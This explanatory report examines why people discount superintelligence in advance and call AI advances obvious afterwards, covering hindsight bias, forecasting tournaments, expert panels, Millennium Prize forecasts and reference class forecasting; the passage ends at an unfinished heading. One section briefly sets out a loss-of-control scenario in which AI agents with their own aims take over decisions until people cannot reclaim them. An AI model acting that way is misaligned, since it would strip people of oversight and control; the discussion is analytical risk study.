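# Why people discount superintelligence in advance and call AI advances obvious afterwards

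## Doubt before an event and certainty after it

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. People disagree about whether anyone will build it, how soon, and how much it would matter. Many give the prospect little weight while it rests on argument alone. When a striking system or result appears, they often say that anyone could have seen it coming, or that it does not count as intelligence after all. Psychologists call the first reaction hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was or how strongly they expected it.

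A recent example of this doubt comes from mathematics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of them when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this within 27 years. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", as Benjamin Todd recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Anyone reading these forecasts today already knows the result, which makes it hard to judge how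 reasonable 27 years seemed in 2023.

### Where the discussion came from

The discussion began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Yudkowsky worked on AI at the Singularity Institute, but the chapter covers catastrophes of every kind, including asteroids and engineered viruses. He took findings from the experimental psychology of judgment and considered how each would affect someone's judgment of a disaster that has never happened.

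Hindsight bias, he argued, makes disasters look easier to prevent than they were. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been warning signs. Attending to the O-rings seems the obvious remedy now, but without hindsight the engineers would have had to attend to every warning sign that looked as serious.

The same bias can also produce doubt about the next event. Drawing on the writer Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, Yudkowsky argued that people who remember the past as predictable conclude that the future is predictable too. Because they underestimate how often events surprised them, they see little reason to change the beliefs they forecast with. The lessons they do draw are narrow. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US aviation regulator banned box-cutters from aircraft, but people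 did not learn the general lesson, to prepare for disasters that no one expects. Studies also suggested that people living on flood plains prepare only for losses as large as those from recent floods. No one has lived through a human extinction, so Yudkowsky inferred that people will tend to underestimate that risk.

Yudkowsky himself extended these findings from floods and shuttles to human extinction. He noted that no experimental literature yet existed on the psychology of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its long-term future. He also warned that any uncomfortable truth will resemble some known bias, so someone who has learned the list of biases can dismiss every unwelcome argument by diagnosing the person who makes it. He advised looking for factual errors first and, if there are none, leaving the psychology alone. Someone who wants the annual probability of an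 asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later wrote about people who can foresee that new evidence will alarm them. *ASI existential risk* (2025), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, traces much of the disagreement to differences in how much it takes to convince people.

### The claims at issue

The argument people doubt has three parts. One is that AI may come to surpass humans at nearly everything. Forecasters often ask about a lower bar, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines mainly as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another common term, transformative AI, means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky set out the term in 2016 for the philanthropic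 funder Open Philanthropy, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, and meant it to be more inclusive than "superintelligence". A system could lack many human abilities and still transform society. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

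Another part is that change may be fast. The usual argument is that AI will do AI research, so each gain in ability will speed up the work that produces the next. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest current version of this argument. It starts from an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this, it forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means an AI so good that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than give up the AI.

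The remaining part is that humans may lose control of such systems or gain dangerous powers from them. In Nielsen's loss-of-control story, AI agents with their own aims take over more and more decisions until people cannot take them back. In the other story, the AI obeys a user who wants a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. Nielsen thinks many people find rogue machines implausible and then dismiss the danger altogether, even though an obedient AI could help someone make the virus.

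### Four questions that people run together

Whether a person believes that superintelligence will come, that it will come soon, and that it would be dangerous are separate questions, as is whether they feel or act on those beliefs. The beliefs come in degrees, usually measured by credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. A person can consistently have a high credence that superintelligence will arrive and a low credence that it will arrive by 2035 or do harm.

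A 2023 experiment shows how far the answers can diverge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion among 22 people, half of them sceptical about AI risk and half concerned. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. (According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions.)

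Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group. Much of the gap concerned what happens after powerful AI arrives. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The experiment cannot show how common either position is, because it had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose for their disagreement. It does show that well-informed people can hold the sceptical position while expecting powerful AI.

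A larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, forecast both whether AGI will arrive and when. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Lifland and colleagues would probably find 80% low, but they also expect AI to advance much sooner, with a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Part of the difference in timing comes from the panel's question, which requires a commercial system that costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and agreement from a majority of panellists. Those conditions might add some years to the forecast but are unlikely to add twenty.

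How dangerous people expect AI to be also depends on how fast they expect it to advance. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a later survey of the same panel by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports experts' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the people alive. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. Someone who calls the danger small may therefore accept the argument about danger but expect slow progress.

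Labels such as "optimist" obscure the same distinctions. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

People's feelings and actions depend only loosely on how likely they think an event is. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 experiment considered their own forecasts of catastrophe, around 1 in 800, worryingly high. Others can accept a much higher probability and carry on as before. Yudkowsky observed anecdotally that people who would be horrified by a child's cancer diagnosis discuss the end of humanity with perfect calm. He also cited experimental evidence involving smaller stakes, in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds.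 The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If concern barely responds to a hundredfold change in the number of birds, someone's lack of alarm about AI is weak evidence of what they believe.

### When doubt is a bias

An unbiased forecaster can give a low probability to something that later happens. If a forecaster gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated claims and one comes true, the forecasts were good, though anyone who looks only at that claim will see a blunder. Forecasts should be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such things happen. Claims given 10%, for example, should come true about one time in ten. Calibration has to be measured over many forecasts, because a single event can't reveal it. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people answered 1,000 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the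 true value. If they had been well calibrated, about 20 true values would have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

A single probability can also hide how much the person giving it doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. A person could reasonably put their confidence that a star will come up at one in six, while also saying that a star could come up on four faces in six. A doubter who cites the first figure and a believer who cites the second may have the same information.

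Contradictory beliefs would show that doubt has become a bias. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave even odds that machines would be able to do so for every occupation only by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put even odds for the "every task" milestone 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

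Different random groups gave these answers, however, so the profession's combined forecast is incoherent, but not necessarily any one researcher's. Grace and colleagues are also cautious about the 2047 and 2116 dates. Respondents may have thought only of physical work when they read "occupations", or may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines could do the work. The incoherence also doesn't show which date is wrong, since it is as consistent with 2047 being too early as with 2116 being too late.

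The other sign of bias is a run of forecasts that miss in the same direction. If a calibrated forecaster names the date by which an event is as likely as not to happen, the event should come early about half the time. The chance that ten independent events all come early is about one in a thousand. But forecasts about AI are seldom independent. If ten questions all depend on whether one trend speeds up, a single wrong guess about the trend produces ten misses, which together are little more evidence of bias than one miss. Todd, who scored about 18 months of AI forecasts and found most of them too slow, gives this as a main reason for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, and he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the old one. Misses are better evidence of bias when they continue after the forecaster has seen the earlier ones.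 Todd changed his method by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts then improved.

The test also applies to people who expect superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018, but by 2006 he had called that forecast "complete gibberish". Strong believers can also underestimate how fast AI will progress. Lifland and colleagues now infer an AI-driven acceleration from METR's figures. Less than three months before their November 2026 update, that acceleration had less than a 4% chance under their most aggressive model.

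Argument alone has not settled which side is miscalibrated. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. There is no track record for forecasts of extinction by 2100, but there is now one for the pace of AI progress, covering several years of dated forecasts.

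## How forecasts of AI progress compare with what happened

In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The benchmarks included MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. AI did far better than the forecasters expected. Steinhardt ran a follow-up contest for 2023, and the forecasts were too low again, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

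Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margin. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* instead reports that experts were further off than forecasters, but in both accounts both groups underestimated progress. Two contests are limited evidence, though the second underestimate came after the first was known.

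### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues reported on this tournament. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

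The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated language models on three benchmarks. Superforecasters gave the results a 9.3% chance on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

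The chance of all four outcomes together depends on how closely they were linked. All four depended on general improvement in language models, so a forecaster in 2022 could reasonably have expected them to arrive together or not at all. In that extreme case, the chance of all four equals the chance of the least likely one, which is about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. Multiplying the probabilities, which treats the outcomes as unrelated and each group as a single forecaster, gives much lower chances of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts.

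The right figure lies between those extremes, probably much nearer the second pair. An expert with a record like that may have been unlucky. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' record, even on the most forgiving assumption, and the results of Steinhardt's contests also make it less plausible. But the superforecasters' record and the contests partly count the same surprise twice, because both include MATH and MMLU and cover the same few years.

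On climate technology, by contrast, participants overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. So these forecasters did not underrate technology in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate only on AI. They may have done better there partly because they were optimistic about technology, as well as because they knew more about it.

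Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would predict AI benchmarks very poorly, so its success across the whole set is no reason to expect AI to stop advancing. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

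Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with views on extinction or other long-term risks. The results on these questions therefore don't justify dismissing the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe because they missed the Olympiad forecast, or trusting those estimates because of their general reputation. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

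### Forecasters who did better

Some forecasters came much closer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though seldom more than five years, and most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

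| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
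| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, with Cybench the clear exception, and respondents erred in both directions. They overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified and greatly overestimated public concern. They badly underestimated revenue, even though few groups were more bullish about AI. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

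Their stated uncertainty was reasonable too. Some respondents gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On average across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges did, including 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for revenue. People in the general-knowledge experiment that Yudkowsky described did far worse.

The survey gives little support for the idea that people who expect superintelligence soon are better forecasters of AI. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, though the difference could be due to chance. A more likely explanation for why the survey's respondents did better than the tournament's participants is that they were forecasting one year ahead and had recent benchmark scores, whereas the participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT's release and were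 looking up to three years ahead.

The accurate median on FrontierMath also combines two opposite errors. While the survey was still open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record on that benchmark from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, but o3's result led people to expect slightly too much, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

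Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The other groups gave broadly similar answers.

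The experts' forecasts varied widely around those medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least even odds by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Experts with low forecasts doubted that existing kinds of AI could produce the new concepts such a proof would need. Some also pointed out how rarely anyone solves these problems. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, as saying in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious".

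On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to the company's account, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its AI agents found the solution in about 88 hours, and computer verification took another 17. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he worked with Anthropic's model Claude and that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two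 independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

AI has therefore solved two Millennium problems, well before the end of 2027, but the 2027 question may still resolve as "No". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact rules. A "Yes" requires credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that humans found one and testify to substantial AI help. If the institute makes no credible report, the answer is "No". The help counts as substantial only if a majority of five mathematicians in the relevant field agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

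The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it, according to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). Even if OpenAI's September release counts as a qualifying publication, the institute could not award the prize before September 2028.

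LEAP's rules, however, require only a credible report of a solution and do not mention a prize. The Clay Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem "has apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defends an unhurried evaluation. A lenient judge might accept these statements as credible reports, while a strict one would wait for the formal process. If the judge is strict, a forecaster who gave 2% for 2027 will get an excellent score even though AI solved two of the problems in that period.

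Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains his 2% forecast for 2027 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He noticed the two-year rule and inferred that a "Yes" for 2027 would need a published solution before the end of 2025. His 2% reflected an institution's procedure rather than doubt about AI, since he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's medians.

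Many other low forecasters mentioned the same rule, so it probably lowered the panel's figures for 2027 and 2030, but it can't account for all of the doubt. The median expert's figure for 2027 was five times Mayland's, which suggests that many experts did not apply the rule strictly.

The 2040 forecasts are more revealing, because a two-year delay hardly matters over fifteen years. The only award so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the solution. Even with a delay that long, AI would have until about 2033 to find a proof. Yet the median expert gave a 40% chance that no qualifying solution would come by 2040, and the most sceptical tenth gave at least 90%. They must have doubted that AI could do the mathematics, or at least that it would play a large enough part.

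Forecasters on Metaculus had similar expectations. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, which is stricter than LEAP's standard. The median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people took part, so the agreement adds little evidence.

### What one surprising event can prove

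Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that LEAP's experts are well calibrated and that they underrate AI so badly that their 10% claims come true 30% of the time. If one of those claims then comes true, the probability that the experts underrate AI rises from 50% to 75%, because the event was three times as likely if they do. That still leaves a 25% chance that they are well calibrated. Someone who started out more confident in the experts would end up less suspicious of them.

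The same arithmetic can be used to compare individual forecasters. Ignoring the waiting period, an expert who gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem by 2030 thought success was five times as likely as one who gave it 10%. The first expert deserves more credit now, but could have reached 50% by trusting a company's publicity.

The Riemann proof adds less evidence than it seems to. OpenAI says it had noticed a "step change" in an internal model's performance and then tried the model on every open Millennium problem. One improvement in AI can bring several problems within reach, so a second solution soon after the first is much less surprising than the first. The two proofs came from rival companies, so they are not quite the same event, but they are also not independent events that each had a 10% chance.

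The comparison also depends on which forecasts people remember. Few will go back to the questions in the same survey about drug sales or electricity use to see whether the experts were right. If critics pick the Millennium question because its outcome astonished them, they are choosing a forecast they already know was wrong. A fair test would score every question the panel answered and group together those that depend on the same advance in AI.

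### How expectations moved before the proofs

The panel had begun to expect more from AI before either proof appeared. In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the organisers asked how much AI would affect society by the end of 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is an event on the scale of the rise of humans. They repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

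Over those nine months the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. The scale is roughly logarithmic. If each level stands for a technology about ten times rarer than the level below, as the names from decade to millennium imply, the experts moved to a technology about 1.6 times rarer, the superforecasters to one about 2.5 times rarer, and the public to one about 1.2 times rarer.

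Superforecasters started below the experts and had closed about half the gap by spring. They may have been learning from their record on AI, or just reacting to the same news as everyone else from a lower starting point. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, but 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down, a good deal of movement that the averages don't show.

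The organisers never planned to resolve the question, because they consider a technology's impact too subjective to score. So no one will be able to say which of these answers was right, whereas anyone can check a forecast about an Olympiad medal.

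## Judging AI by the record of similar predictions

Many of the LEAP panellists who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years after the Clay Institute announced the prizes in 2000. These panellists were taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. The alternative, the inside view, is to forecast from the details and causes of the particular case, such as how fast AI is improving at proofs.

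The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noticed the distinction in the 1970s, while leading a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls that after a year of weekly meetings they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

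Fox, like everyone else, had guessed about two years. He knew what had happened to the other teams, but he had not connected it with his own team until Kahneman asked. After a few minutes' discussion, the team carried on as if nothing had happened. They finished the book eight years later, and the schools never used it.

The team had extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were the easy ones. They also could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that would hold them up. Each of these was unlikely, but some such setback was not, and the other teams' completion times already included the delays from their own setbacks. Someone taking the outside view therefore allows for such delays without having to imagine what will cause them.

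Kahneman considers the accuracy of Fox's range a fluke and doesn't offer the story as evidence for the method. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes an experiment that is better evidence. New college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores before asking for a prediction, and that group's predictions were 20% lower, though still too high.

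### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed reference class forecasting, a formal way to take the outside view. A planner first chooses a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian dam, gives 20 to 30 projects as the typical minimum.

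The planner then finds the distribution of outcomes in the class, for example how much each project cost, and judges where the new project belongs in it. That judgment is usually too optimistic, so the planner finally moves it towards the class average. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely such judgments have matched results in the past, measured by a correlation between 0 and 1. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives an example in which a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation is 0.6. The adjusted forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. The planner would keep the original guess if the correlation were 1 and use the average if it were 0.

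Forecasting from the record of similar projects was first used in practice in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies, for a total of about £319 million. An independent review used the record of 46 comparable rail projects and concluded that a budget of £357 million would still have a 50% chance of being too small. Cutting that risk to 20% would take £400 million.

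Transport planners had good reason to change how they forecast costs. Their forecasts had been off by an average of 44.7% for rail and 20.4% for roads, and had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed several hundred forecasts and found none that used a reference class.

He also says that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Superintelligence would be an unfamiliar technology and, if the people worried about it are right, could have unprecedented consequences.

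### The base rate for Millennium problems

The panellists' argument about the Millennium problems is easy to check. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in the reference class, was one solution in 25 years. If solutions come at random at that constant rate, the chance of none within t years is exp(−t/25), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−t/25).

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who explained his method to the Forecasting Research Institute, rejected this reference class because the problems are much older than the prizes. By his rough estimate, they are about 100 years old on average. Seven problems open for 100 years each give 700 problem-years, during which one was solved. At that rate, the six remaining problems would yield one solution about every 117 years.

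| By the end of | Years from September 2025 | Base rate: one solution in 25 years | Base rate: one solution in 700 problem-years | Median expert on the LEAP panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.3 | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| 2030 | 5.3 | 19% | 4% | 20% |
| 2040 | 15.3 | 46% | 12% | 60% |

Both base-rate columns are this report's own calculations, not LEAP's or Mayland's. They give the chance of a solution by anyone, whereas the experts forecast a solution by AI or with its substantial help. Yet the experts' answers for 2027 and 2030 almost exactly match the 25-year base rate. If they expected solutions to keep coming at that rate, they must also have expected AI to play a large part in nearly all of them. The match may be a coincidence, since panellists with high forecasts mostly ignored base rates and the median falls between their forecasts and those of the doubters.

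Mayland's reference class gives figures that are too low because the Clay Institute chose only problems that were still open in 2000, so none of them could have been solved in the years before. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was open for more than 350 years but isn't on the list because Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Mayland didn't rely on the class, and gave 40% for 2030, about ten times what it implies, mainly because Demis Hassabis had predicted that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems.

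The 25-year class avoids this flaw but contains only one solution. At the usual 95% confidence level, one solution in 25 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in a thousand years to one every four and a half years. The chance of a solution by the end of 2030 could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 69%.

Forecasting from a constant rate also means assuming that nothing important has changed about who, or what, is working on the problems. The panel mainly had to judge whether AI would change that rate. Suppose a forecaster in September 2025 thought it 80% likely that the old rate would continue and 20% likely that AI would raise the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 to 60%. The combined forecast is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 19%, which is twice the base rate. More than half of that 19% comes from the AI scenario, even though the forecaster thinks it is unlikely.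 (This too is the report's own calculation, and the 20% and 60% are only illustrative.)

To stay at 10%, the forecaster would have to give the AI model a weight of only about 2%. One mathematician on the panel had a strong argument against such a model: gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a career. That is a good reason to think the model is probably wrong, but hardly enough to put the odds at 50 to 1 against it two months after AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad.

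### The record of failed AI predictions

Doubters can also cite AI predictions that predate the Millennium problems. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for two months and ten men to study how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in one summer. They also thought the main obstacle was writing the programs, not the computers' limited speed and memory.

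Two years later Herbert Simon gave a talk, published in 1958, that he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of the field. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics considered beautiful. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 30 years late. AI has now clearly met the theorem prediction too, but if the Navier–Stokes solution was the first to qualify, it came 59 years late.

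The economist Timothy Taylor reprints the predictions in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020). He suspects that leading experts can be so excited by advances in their field that they underestimate the difficulties. Simon had defended the predictions in an exchange of emails, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), calling the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again for the same reasons.

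Other forecasters kept pushing back their dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent" machine to 1994, give or take ten years. Governments lost patience. The United States cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and in the 1970s Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

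In Fake Nous' *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer uses this history to argue for calm. He writes that AI researchers tend to make exaggerated predictions and that people in general tend to predict disasters that never come. He concludes that people should discount predictions of disaster, including their own, to correct for that bias.

Some of Huemer's examples are weak. He includes HAL 9000 and Skynet, the computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, although a film's setting is not a forecast. He also lists three predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 2005, but two of them are for 2029 and the late 2030s, so they can't have failed yet. Another example is a 1970 quotation in *Life* magazine, in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied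 having said it, and Huemer later added a note that the quotation may be bogus.

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and found that people often exaggerate the early AI hype. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and some face-to-face services. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years. The largest group, 42%, expected it to take more than 50 years, or until after 2022.

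The optimism was also briefer than Huemer implies. Muehlhauser says it peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the 1980s seems to have been mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three published between 1971 and 1992. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish a date. So the record of false alarms about human-level AI consists largely of one period of optimism among a few people who knew each other, which is much weaker evidence than dozens of independent failures would be.

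Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates, especially from people who underrate the difficulties, but they are weak evidence that a technology will never arrive. Until it does, every expired prediction of its arrival is a failure, whether the technology is one year away or will never come. In 1996 someone could have pointed to nearly forty years of disappointment about chess computers, and a computer beat the world champion the next year. Warnings of human extinction are an extreme case, since no one would be left to record a correct one.

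### Which class AI belongs to

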